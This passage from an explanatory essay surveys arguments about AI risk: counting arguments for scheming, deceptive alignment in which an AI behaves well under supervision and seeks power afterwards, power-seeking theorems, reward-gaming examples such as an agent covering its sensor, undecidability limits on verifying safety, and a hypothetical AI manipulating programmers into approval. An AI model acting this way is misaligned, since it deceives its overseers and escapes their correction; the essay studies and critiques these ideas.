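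The author and the reader disagreed less than it first seemed. The author accepted that counting possible goals provides some evidence, and the reader accepted that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the odds. Training data is also the kind of specific information the reader was asking for. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text about what people want, and its developers then reward it for being helpful. Whether this is enough depends on the training and can't be determined from the size of the space of possible goals.

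### Systems that know they are in training

The comparison with overfitting works less well for a schemer. An overfitted network does badly on the first new examples it gets, but a schemer would do well on them because doing well is part of its plan. Both an honest system and a schemer would pass tests on new examples, so the fact that networks pass them doesn't show which of the two training would produce.

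*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how this could happen. An AI with misaligned goals would behave as people wanted as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. It would therefore earn high reward in training, which would reinforce the misaligned goals behind its good behaviour. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly.

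If that is right, training may do very little to narrow down the goals of a sufficiently capable system. A reader replying to Belrose and Pope imagined a specification that reads "the goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in the computer's memory. This is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and it does just as well in training if every goal gives a good enough planner a reason to produce the right answers. Suppose the goal takes up 10 bits and only one way of filling them means "helpfulness". Then 1,023 of the 1,024 possible goals are wrong, but a system with any of them would do as well in training as a helpful one.

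For deception to work, the system has to understand its training and plan around it. The reader agreed that agents trained to play CoinRun are far from able to do this, and wasn't sure it was a good way to think about the best language models either. Deception also takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. But the reader argued that anyone worried about powerful AGI already assumes a system that can plan and deceive, so it doesn't matter how rare those abilities are among networks in general.

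Belrose and Pope think that how networks learn makes scheming unlikely. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with scheming. They put the chance that future AI systems will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

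Belrose and Pope's estimate of one in a thousand for scheming seems far too confident. The point about shallow networks has weakened since 2024, because models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and don't have to fit a whole plan into one pass through the network. Refuting the counting argument removes only one reason to expect scheming. To justify a probability that low, Belrose and Pope would need strong evidence about what training does produce, and a general preference for smooth functions isn't nearly enough.

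### Is there a separate goal to swap?

The argument from "the goal is" also assumes that a system's goal is separate from the rest of it. Carlsmith describes this picture as a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-achieving engine", which immediately starts pursuing any new goal put in the slot.

Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce systems with an engine that can serve any goal. Such an engine has to keep a lot of information that is useless for its present goal, and it can't take shortcuts that work only for a particular task. Networks trained as a whole for one task usually do better than networks put together from separate, reusable parts. On their view, a trained system has a collection of habits that different situations activate, and a "goal" is just our way of summarising the resulting behaviour. If so, we can't change the system's goal and leave everything else the same, so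 it is unclear what permuting its goals would mean.

Belrose and Pope argue that even a system with an explicit objective may not pursue it in the way people fear. In one example, a hospital uses a language model to suggest plans for an operation. A second program, trained on past cases, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the hospital follows the plan with the lowest score. If the model suggests a very large number of plans, the winning one may be absurd, such as having the staff clean the operating room all day and never operate. But Belrose and Pope see no reason why it would be to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery, because that doesn't resemble the low-risk plans in the training data.

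This system can optimise very hard without becoming Omohundro's chess robot, but that depends on how the second program scores plans. If that program could accurately predict the consequences of a plan it had never seen before, it might give blackmail an excellent score. We therefore have to look at what a system's inner objective measures to find out whether the system would behave like the chess robot.

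Belrose and Pope also use an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, which are also small black dots. Fodor thought natural selection could not make the frog aim at flies rather than at dots, since both aims catch the same number of flies. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no hidden fact about the frog's real aim. They argue that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave properly in the situations they are likely to meet, and that training has the same fairly easy task.

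That works as long as the situations stay familiar. Someone who flicks black pellets at the frog will soon find out that the two aims are different, whether or not we call either of them a goal. Krakovna and Kramar are asking how a system will behave in new situations like this one. Their proof may give the wrong answer, but the question remains even if we drop the word "goal".

### Aiming the training process

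*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* requires the training process to be retargetable, but the trained system doesn't need to contain a separate, replaceable goal. The theorem can apply if changing the rewards reliably changes what the finished agent brings about, however the agent works inside.

Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as an example. Suppose an agent's developers reward it for the items it holds at the end of the game. There is a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. If the key is worth more, the agent may stay in the first room. If the developers swap the two rewards, it leaves to get the sword.

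But this happens only if the training process is good enough to find the sword. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, whatever the items are worth. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can probably be retargeted by changing the rewards.

Turner and Tadepalli suspect that this is a general pattern and that better training methods will be more retargetable. If so, agents could look harmless only because they can't yet learn the long sequences of actions needed to keep themselves switched on. This is a serious argument, because developers want methods that can train an agent for almost any task, and such a method is retargetable more or less by definition.

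The result depends, though, on whether the rewards redirect the player's moves or the outcomes it reaches. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it starts by moving down. If training simply rewards some first moves more than others, then for four in five ways of assigning the rewards, the player learns one of the other moves and dies. If training instead rewards where the player ends up, most reward functions keep it alive, because it can end up in many more places if it lives. Turner and Tadepalli consider a process less worrying, but also less useful, if it is retargetable only over moves.

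Retargetability also gives developers more control. Any reasonable training method will teach the agent to stay at the start of the game if developers reward it only there, and a strong enough method will teach it to finish the game if they move that reward to the end. The danger then depends on how accurately developers can direct training toward the goals they intend, which we can't work out from the number of possible goals.

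Turner became much more sceptical of the 2021 theorems. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post explaining them, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does in reinforcement learning, though he considered his work with Tadepalli more realistic.

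The theorems describe an agent that chooses whatever maximises its reward function. In practice, the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network's weights. This makes some behaviour more likely, but the trained network need not have reward as its goal, or even represent it. Someone who learned to cook because their parents praised them may go on cooking for years without caring about praise.

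This doesn't change the mathematics. If a trained network does make plans to reach some outcome, the theorems might still apply to it, with the learned goal in place of the reward function, which is how Krakovna and Kramar use them. But somebody would first have to show by other means that the network plans in this way, because the theorems can't establish it.

### What small trained agents have learned

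CoinRun also shows how much an agent's goal can depend on its training data. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to run right. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, a reader pointed out that when the coin was elsewhere in just a couple of per cent of training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin instead. It did so even though it could have learned any of astronomically many bizarre rules that matched those few episodes and nothing else.

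So a small change to the data turned one goal into another, and neither looked like a random draw. Similarly, Goldstein's networks performed almost equally well on the training data, but their test scores ranged from little better than guessing to nearly perfect, depending on what else the researchers had trained them to do. Knowing a network's architecture, or even its training score, wouldn't have been enough to predict its test score.

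Another participant still thought that unintended ways of generalising vastly outnumber the intended ones, even after giving more weight to the ways that networks favour. The first reader asked why this argument wouldn't also rule out everything that deep learning does well. Language models, for example, can follow instructions in other languages even though their instruction training was in English.

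That is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks training can never produce what its developers want. But the people who fixed CoinRun knew what had gone wrong and could easily move the coin. Developers can't add examples of a situation they haven't thought of. Some situations, such as a real opportunity to take over, are too dangerous to stage, so developers would have to rely on simulations, which a capable system might recognise.

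Thorstad describes other agents whose behaviour looks a bit like Omohundro's drive for resources. One learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful by chopping as fast as it could, and in new surroundings it destroyed the forest.

These agents gathered resources for a different reason than the chess robot. The robot works out that more computing power would help it win. The key collector kept gathering keys even when they no longer helped it open chests, apparently because collecting keys had coincided with success in training. Predicting this would require knowing how common keys and chests were in the training environment, and knowing that keys are useful for many goals wouldn't help.

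Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing. In another of Thorstad's examples, they rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes. Because the fault was in the reward, even an agent that learned exactly the goal its developers specified would have let them die.

Thorstad doesn't think these failures will grow into catastrophes. Most of them involve very simple systems, and training on a wider range of situations should make such mistakes less likely. Broader training probably does help, as it did in CoinRun.

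Thorstad adds that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a bad idea. Like GPT-4o's answer about tumours, that is only weak evidence of how a model would act. Similarly, the experiment with imaginary sponsors suggests that a model could rank having power highly without doing anything to get it.

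## What do undecidability theorems rule out?

A system can pass every test its developers give it and still do harm in a situation they didn't think of. They could be more confident if they examined its program and proved that it will never do harm. Theorems from the theory of computation limit what such proofs can achieve, and some writers conclude that nobody will ever be able to show that an AGI is safe.

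The theorems concern undecidable questions. A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly for every program.

### From halting to harm

An early example of an undecidable problem, from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, is determining whether a program will halt (finish running) or run for ever. Suppose a procedure H could determine, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to predict whether that program halts when run on its own text. If H predicts that it halts, D loops for ever, and if H predicts that it loops, D halts. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and no such procedure can exist.

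Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used this result to prove that no checker can correctly sort every program into safe and unsafe. For any program M and its input, they construct a new program that first runs M and then carries out a specific harmful act. Running M harms nobody, because it only rearranges symbols inside a computer, so the new program does harm if and only if M halts. A perfect safety checker would therefore tell us whether M halts, for every M, which no algorithm can do.

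For example, suppose M checks the even numbers from 4 upward and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. To judge the combined program, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, proposed in 1742, that no such number exists.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, covers far more than harm. It states that every property of what a program computes is undecidable, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. What a program computes is the output, if any, that it gives for each input. Properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines, can be easy to check. The proof again builds a program that runs M first and then a second part. If M never halts, the new program never gives an output. We choose the second part so that whether the new program has the property depends on whether M halts.

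Neither proof depends on anything about intelligence. If we replace the harmful act with printing the letter X, we get a proof that no procedure can tell which programs print an X.

Rice's theorem is about what a program computes, but the harm a machine does also depends on what its outputs control. The same program could steer a toy car or a lorry. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) treats an intelligent machine as a physical system that acts on the world through its program, and concludes that we can't in general use Rice's theorem to determine whether traits such as being contained or moral are decidable. This casts doubt on Alfonseca and colleagues' further claim that Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether a machine displays intelligence. Their proof about harm doesn't use Rice's theorem, so it still holds for any machine whose program can command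 a harmful act.

### Every program, or one program

It is easy to confuse what the theorem establishes with a much stronger claim:

- *True*: no checker is right about every program.
- *False*: there is a program that no checker is right about.

The second claim is false because, for any single program, either a checker that always returns "safe" or one that always returns "unsafe" is right. These checkers are useless because we need a proof about the program to know which one is right. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof.

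Undecidability theorems rule out a general procedure that works in every case, but some particular cases can still be proved. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge illustrates this in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* with Pythagoras' theorem, which has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Researchers have also proved that an operating system correctly implements its specification. *Design implement and verify*, a LessWrong discussion, adds that if Rice's theorem ruled out safe AI, it would seem to rule out all useful software too. Even Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

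Still, while a particular program can sometimes be proved safe, a safe program may have no such proof. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and do harm only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove this from those axioms alone.

CSER also argues that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. That is reasonable for handwritten software, but tiny programs that nobody designed can be very hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of Turing machines (very simple idealised computers) with five working states. The longest-running one then known to halt took 47,176,870 steps. About 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge,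 an online collaboration, settled all the remaining cases with computer-checked proofs.

So people can settle hard cases even though no procedure settles all of them, but a program that fits on one line can take years of work. Like these machines, a trained neural network comes from an automatic search, and nobody wrote it with an explanation in mind of why it would work.

### A checker that can return "don't know"

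The proof that there is no perfect checker assumes that the checker gives a verdict on every program. Builders can drop this assumption and use a checker that returns either "safe" or "don't know", and is always right when it returns "safe". A checker that always returned "don't know" would meet this standard but would be useless, so a better one looks for features of the code that guarantee safety.

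Suppose a program controls a water heater, and harm means setting the heater above 60 degrees. The checker returns "safe" if every command to the heater must pass through a final line that replaces any number above 60 with 60. It can confirm this from the code without working out what the rest of the program does. It would still return "safe" if the rest included a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, even if nobody knew whether that search would end.

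But such a checker must fail to approve infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only a finite number, we could add those to a list of approved programs. Then "don't know" would always mean "unsafe", and we would have a perfect checker, which can't exist.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove another limit on systems that can return "don't know". They show that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

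In the simplest case, a system A judges whether programs always halt, and A itself always finishes and gives the same answer each time. Panigrahy and Sharan build a program that runs A on the program's own text, then loops for ever if A returns "halts" and stops at once if A returns anything else. If A is safe, it can't return "halts", because that answer would be false, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this proof and conclude that the program halts, but A can't give that answer.

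The theorem is correct, but it defines AGI so strictly that failing on a single problem disqualifies a system. People can fail in the same way. If someone asks you "Will you answer no to this question?", you can't truthfully answer yes or no. If you stay silent, everyone else knows that the right answer was no. We don't usually conclude from this that you lack general intelligence. A second system could give the correct answer about the program that A fails on, although it would fail on some other program.

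"Safe" here also means truthful, so the theorem doesn't imply that an AGI would hurt anyone. Panigrahy and Sharan say there may be looser, still useful definitions under which safety, trust and AGI are compatible. But they prove a similar limit for systems that give probabilities that are accurate on average instead of definite answers.

### Legg's failed proof

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg once thought he had an argument that Friendly AI would fail. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for advanced AI that reliably benefits people. The argument came up in the comments on *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky's 2008 post warning against generalising about all minds.

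AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky had remarked in the post that it was "awfully stupid" for a mind of infinite power, because it couldn't recognise itself in a mirror. Legg asked whether anybody had a real proof of this, because intuitions about such models are often wrong. Yudkowsky replied that his proof was at least as formal as Legg's proof that Friendly AI was impossible, which Yudkowsky had refuted. Legg conceded that his "proof" had failed, and added that it had never been formal either and that there was a lesson in that.

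The lesson applied to Yudkowsky's remark about AIXI as much as to Legg's own argument. Legg later did prove a related theorem in his doctoral thesis. He showed that very powerful prediction algorithms must be complex, and that mathematicians can't discover them by analysis because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Nintil's *On the possible futility of friendly AI research* (2016) suggested that a similar proof might show that nobody can prove an AI friendly.

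A reader of the essay pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Even if we can't prove that an AI is powerful, we may be able to prove that *if* it is powerful, it is safe. The water heater's limit of 60 degrees, for example, holds whether the program behind it is brilliant or useless, so a proof of safety doesn't have to include a proof of competence.

### Building systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can judge whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They conclude that developers should build systems with guarantees from the start, not try to check them afterwards. Developers would begin with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This method can produce infinitely many systems, all of which have the property.

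Their main example is halting. A basic neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, so it always finishes, and so does a chain of several such networks. There are also programming languages in which every program halts, for example because the number of times each loop repeats must be fixed before the loop starts. Nobody has to solve the halting problem for programs in these languages, but the languages can't express some computations that would also have finished.

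Melo and colleagues then add a filter, a "judge" program that checks the network's input and output and replaces any output it rejects with a harmless default. The system's final output therefore always passes the judge's check, whatever happens inside the network. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), a later version of the paper, compares this filter with constitutional classifiers, which block harmful outputs from language models. Those classifiers learn from examples of harmful and harmless text, so they come without a proof.

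Melo and colleagues also claim that once a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable, including whether it is aligned. This is true of their networks because the input has a fixed length of L bits, which leaves only 2^L inputs to try, but it isn't true of always-halting programs in general. For any program M, we can write another that receives a number n, runs M for n steps, and does harm if M has finished by then. The new program halts on every input, but it is safe on every input only if M never halts. A perfect safety checker for always-halting programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

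Developers often turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. Melo and colleagues point out that the loop can remove the guarantee that the agent halts. They suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps, and a penalty that grows with running time until it outweighs any possible reward. The penalty would stop an agent that maximises its utility function, such as Omohundro's chess robot. The counter works whatever the agent's goals, as long as the agent can't alter it.

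Neither addition makes a sequence of actions safe. A judge that checks one output at a time could approve ten bank transfers that together empty an account. Someone also has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty.

Undecidability alone doesn't support a preference for guarantees from the start, because the theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, such as a trained network. The better reason is practical. Builders can choose a design they know how to check, as chip-makers do.

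### Does generality make a system uncheckable?

The programs verified so far have been fairly simple, and a defender of the impossibility arguments can reply that an AGI wouldn't be. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify programs for jobs such as train scheduling, but argue that this approach can't help with a superintelligence, which would take the state of the world as its input and could simulate any other program.

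Undecidability can arise even for a single system, because the undecidable question can be about the system's inputs. Suppose a fixed system runs whatever code people send it. Someone could send it any program M followed by a harmful command, which runs only if M halts, so no procedure can predict for every input whether the system will do harm.

But a system can run any code without giving that code any power over the world. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues relies on this, since it assumes that running M is harmless because M is cut off from everything outside. If the system isolates all the code it receives in the same way, the code can't carry out the harmful command, even though nobody can predict what it will compute.

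In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways. Irreducible roughly means that there is no quicker way to find out what the system will do than to run it. Such a system can still have provable limits. For example, nobody can say in advance which move a strong chess program will choose, but a few lines of code can ensure that it is legal.

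Limits on chess moves or water temperature are easy to state, but limits on a system that advises a government or writes software for other people to run are much harder, because the harm may come from what people do with its output. We could cut the system off from people, but then it would be of little use. A more general system is harder to check because it affects more things, and nobody can write down exactly what counts as harm in all of them. This difficulty does not come from Rice's theorem.

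### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that the tension follows from theorems about computation for AGIs that stay the same, modify themselves, or supervise one another.

The argument begins by applying Rice's theorem to an AGI that can carry out any computation. The theorem is about all programs, so it doesn't immediately follow that safety is undecidable among AGIs alone. But if we give a safe AGI a background routine that runs a program M and does harm if M halts, the result is still an AGI, and it is safe if and only if M never halts. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no procedure can correctly judge the safety of every AGI. However, builders can leave the routine out, and the argument doesn't rule out a proof that the original AGI is safe.

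Gumbau Mezquita next considers the reply that real machines are finite. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, but argues that an AGI needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might turn itself into. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all and only the logical statements that are true of every finite structure. But his theorem covers structures of every finite size, whereas an AGI confined to a data centre with fixed memory has finitely many possible configurations. The theorem also rules out only a procedure that works for all statements, and many individual statements about finite structures are easy to prove. For example, every finite queue of people has a last person.

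The paper's main new result is about self-modification, in which an update rule turns each version of a program into the next. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, that it doesn't repair a program that never gives any output, and that the next version depends only on what the present one computes. Given these assumptions, no procedure can tell, for every starting program, whether the update will leave its safety unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem, since whether the update leaves a program's safety unchanged is a property of what that program computes.

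The last assumption excludes most realistic cases. Two networks with different weights can give identical outputs, but further training would usually change them differently. Their next versions therefore depend on more than what they compute now.

Gumbau Mezquita derives a "Safety-Generality Dichotomy" from this theorem. The dichotomy is that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general. The conclusion doesn't follow, as another example with the heater shows.

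Suppose each program is a timetable that sets a temperature for every hour, and a timetable is safe if no entry is above 60. The update rule moves the timetable forward by one hour, unless the first entry is exactly 1, in which case it replaces every entry with 100. This meets the theorem's assumptions, since a timetable that always sets 1 degree is safe until the rule changes it. No procedure can therefore determine, for every starting timetable, whether it will stay safe. But if the starting entries are 20 plus each successive digit of π, every entry lies between 20 and 29, so the timetable never triggers the replacement and provably stays safe forever. It also never stops changing, because the digits of π never settle into a repeating pattern.

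The timetable is enough to refute the paper's proof, even though it isn't an AGI, because the proof doesn't use the system's generality. The paper also grants that its theorem no longer applies if designers restrict the changes a system can make, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. How much it loses depends on the restriction. For example, a heater controller that can rewrite everything except its limit of 60 degrees loses no improvement that its owner wants.

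If no simple restriction is enough, the system might have to prove that each new version is safe. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of similar successors, and found an obstacle that comes from Löb's theorem. Informally, the theorem implies that a consistent formal system can't in general prove that whatever it proves is true. So an agent can't trust a successor just because it will act only on what the same formal system proves. This is a serious problem for agents that reason about other reasoners, but it doesn't affect a fixed limit on temperature, which holds whatever the successor believes.

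Another option is to test each version before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita considers a scheme that certifies the system with 99.9 per cent confidence, allows one change and then certifies it again. If each certificate has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that a thousand certificates are all correct is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. A frequently changing system therefore needs far more reliable certificates, or a safeguard that covers all the changes at once.

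The paper also argues that one AI can't solve the problem by supervising another. A weak supervisor will overlook some behaviour, while a supervisor strong enough to overlook nothing is itself an AGI and needs its own supervisor. This assumes that any verifier that finishes its work can look at only a limited sample of behaviour. A verifier that only runs tests does have this limit, because a program could behave well on the tested inputs and badly on the rest, but a verifier that reads the code can draw conclusions about every input. For example, if a program doubles whole numbers, we can see that every output will be even without running it.

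A weak supervisor can also check a proof that a stronger system wrote, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the stronger system then couldn't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. This again shows that verification restricts what a system can do, which is a much weaker claim than that a general system can't be verified. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts, in the paper's conclusion, that no universal theorem can establish whether a particular system's changes will ever lead to an undetected failure.

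### The cost of checking a finite machine

Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking, questions about their behaviour are decidable. A computer with b bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2^b states. If it hasn't halted after that many steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Likewise, developers could check a program with a fixed input size by trying every input.

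Checking every input can take too long. With 80 input bits, there are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ inputs, and a computer checking a billion billion per second would finish in two weeks. With 1,000 input bits, enough for a message of 125 characters, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs, or about 10³⁰¹. The same computer, running since the Big Bang, would have checked about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. Melo and colleagues therefore want designers to limit a system to about 2⁸⁰ steps. They regard 2^1,000,000, the number of states of a machine with a million bits of memory, as hopeless.

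A proof can sometimes cover all the inputs at once. Suppose a program gives each of its 1,000 input bits a fixed weight, adds up the weights of the bits that are on, and does harm if the total is above 100. The total is largest when exactly the bits with positive weights are on. Adding up the positive weights, of which there are at most 1,000, therefore shows whether any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs leads to harm.

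A network with many layers may have no such shortcut. Yao (2025) proves in *The Alignment Trap* that checking whether a system is safe on every input is coNP-complete. The proof takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and builds a system that acts safely when its input makes the formula true and causes a catastrophe otherwise. The system is safe on every input only if the formula is always true. One bad input proves the system unsafe, but there is no known way to give a short proof of safety for every safe system. Unless P equals NP, which very few theorists expect, no method can quickly check all such systems.

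Like Rice's theorem, this is a claim about all systems of a certain kind, and the program with 1,000 weights shows that some large systems are easy to check. Yao argues that worst cases matter more for advanced AI, because a capable system with bad goals will look for the rare situations that its developers overlooked, and may behave well until it finds one. That is a good reason to demand that a system be safe on its worst input, but it doesn't show that the system will be among the hardest to check.

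Yao also argues that accepting a small error rate doesn't help. The proof covers any tolerance below the smallest error rate that a faulty system could have, which is 1 in 2^m for a system with m input bits and one bad input. Yao claims that a tolerance of one in a billion lies in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system, but the proof covers that tolerance only for systems with up to 29 input bits. Those systems have at most 537 million inputs, and a computer can try them all. With 30 bits or more, one in a billion is above the smallest possible error rate, so the theorem no longer applies.

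Developers could then test a random sample of inputs. If three billion inputs produced no failure, developers could be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below one in a billion. This works only if the system meets similar inputs in use, which an attacker or a scheming AI would try to prevent. Even that error rate might be too high. Yao calculates that at one error in a billion, an AI making 1,000 decisions a second would fail about every 11.6 days.

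*The Alignment Trap* has two other theorems that are supposed to show that safe systems are vanishingly rare. One is about functions that give a yes or no for every combination of m bits. The paper assumes that exactly one of these functions is safe, and concludes that the safe share is only 1 in 2^(2^m). With ten bits there are 1,024 possible inputs, so the share would be 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴. But if safety requires a particular answer on only five of those inputs, one function in 32 is safe.

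According to the other theorem, safe networks take up no volume among the possible settings of the weights, so a random choice would never produce one. Yao's simulation doesn't fit this claim well, because 186 of 50,000 random policies of a simpler kind (0.372 per cent) met the paper's safety threshold.

The paper ends with three options: limit what AI systems can do, accept some risk, or find new methods that make systems safe by construction. Melo and colleagues recommend something close to the last option.

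### Other impossibility results

*Impossibility Results in AI* sorts dozens of theorems and conjectures by the kind of obstacle involved:

| Kind | Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| deduction | no one procedure or set of axioms covers every case | Rice's theorem, Löb's theorem |
| indistinguishability | different causes produce the same observations | limits on working out people's preferences |
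| induction | limited experience fits many different rules | "no free lunch" theorems |
| trade-offs | reasonable requirements conflict | Arrow's theorem on group decisions |
| intractability | the answer takes too much time or memory | limits on building up machine ethics from the bottom |

The survey also records how well established each result is. It lists Rice's theorem as proved, the proof that AI is uncontrollable as not fully rigorous, and the claim that we can't explain AI decisions as unproved.

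The deductive results rule out a method that would give every safe system a 100 per cent guarantee, but some systems can still have one. The limit on the water heater, for example, is such a guarantee, provided the hardware works. The survey's conclusion that the deductive results rule out 100 per cent guarantees is therefore too strong if it means that no system can have one.

The no-free-lunch theorems are weak for a different reason, because they assume every possible problem is equally likely. Under that assumption, all learning methods do equally well on average. As with the claims about most possible goals, we can infer little about real systems from this result unless real cases resemble random draws from all the possible ones.

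Developers can't avoid some of the other results by choosing a convenient design. Arrow's theorem shows that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The developers of any AI that has to serve several people therefore have to give up one of these conditions.

Tests can also fail to show whether a single AI system is honest. A schemer might pass the same tests as an honest AI, so developers would need another kind of evidence to tell them apart, such as a way to see how the system arrives at its answers.

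## Can a choice of architecture put a system outside the general argument?

Developers who can't check an arbitrary system can still choose which kind to build. Several critics of Omohundro think the right choice would remove the danger, because they believe his argument describes only one kind of machine. The argument assumes that a system has a goal about the world, plans how to reach it, and values nothing else enough to hold it back. The conclusion becomes alarming if the goal also differs from what people want. An architecture puts a system outside the argument only if it makes one of the argument's assumptions false. An ordinary chess program is outside the argument because it has no goal about the world, but it can only play chess. The critics need to find a system that is outside the argument and can do most of the work people do.

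### Logic machines and swarms

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) traces the fears about AI to an unstated assumption about how people will build it. The nanny is an AI whose goal is to make people happy, which it does by putting everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. Loosemore thinks only a "Canonical Logical AI" would do anything so absurd, and that Omohundro's drives belong to this architecture too.

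A Canonical Logical AI stores its knowledge in units that each stand for something in the world, such as a cup or a table. It combines the units into statements, gives each statement a degree of truth, and derives new statements by rules of logic. Its goals are also statements, which it breaks down into subgoals. It chooses its actions by calculating expected utility.

Loosemore proposes a "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence" instead. Its units, which may have no meaning on their own, keep adjusting to one another until together they satisfy many weak constraints as well as they can. A constraint is weak if enough other constraints can outweigh it. Motivation works the same way as thought, so no single goal statement controls what the system does.

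Suppose such a system is choosing how to help an unhappy patient, and it has three constraints. The patient should feel happy (weight 5), agree to the plan (weight 4) and be free to live a normal life (weight 3). A dopamine drip satisfies the first constraint and breaks the other two, for a total violation of 7. Talking to the patient satisfies the last two and half satisfies the first, for a total of 2.5. The system chooses to talk to the patient because that total is lower.

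If training had given happiness a weight of 20, talking would score 10 and the drip would still score 7, so the system would choose the drip for its lower score. A utility function with the same three terms and weights would make the same choices as the system in both cases. The protection therefore comes from having the right considerations with sensible weights, and swarm relaxation doesn't guarantee that. Loosemore's better point is that a system that learns thousands of constraints from experience is less likely to leave out something important than a programmer who writes down one goal.

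Loosemore also compares the number of working examples of each architecture. Nobody has built a Canonical Logical AI with general intelligence, so that count is zero. The count for swarm relaxation is about seven billion, because Loosemore counts every human being as an example.

The comparison with humans is a good reason to doubt that general intelligence requires explicit goals and a utility calculation, but much weaker evidence that swarms are safe. The seven billion people share one evolutionary history, so they are hardly independent examples. Some have started wars, and none could copy themselves or outthink everyone else combined.

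### Would an AI notice that its goal was a mistake?

Loosemore's second argument is supposed to work even if somebody does build a Canonical Logical AI. It grew out of a dispute between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Bill Hibbard. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI whose motivation depends on a neural network trained to recognise smiling faces, and suggested that it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. Hibbard objected that an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a picture from a face.

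Yudkowsky replied that people who say this imagine a ghost in the machine that reads the AI's code and corrects the programmers' mistakes, whereas a real AI would run the code it has. He thought it an extremely good idea to add code that makes the AI check its plans with the programmers, but warned that the AI might then rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check before acting would rewire anyone before checking. The answer depends on whether the AI must check everything it does or only its final plan.

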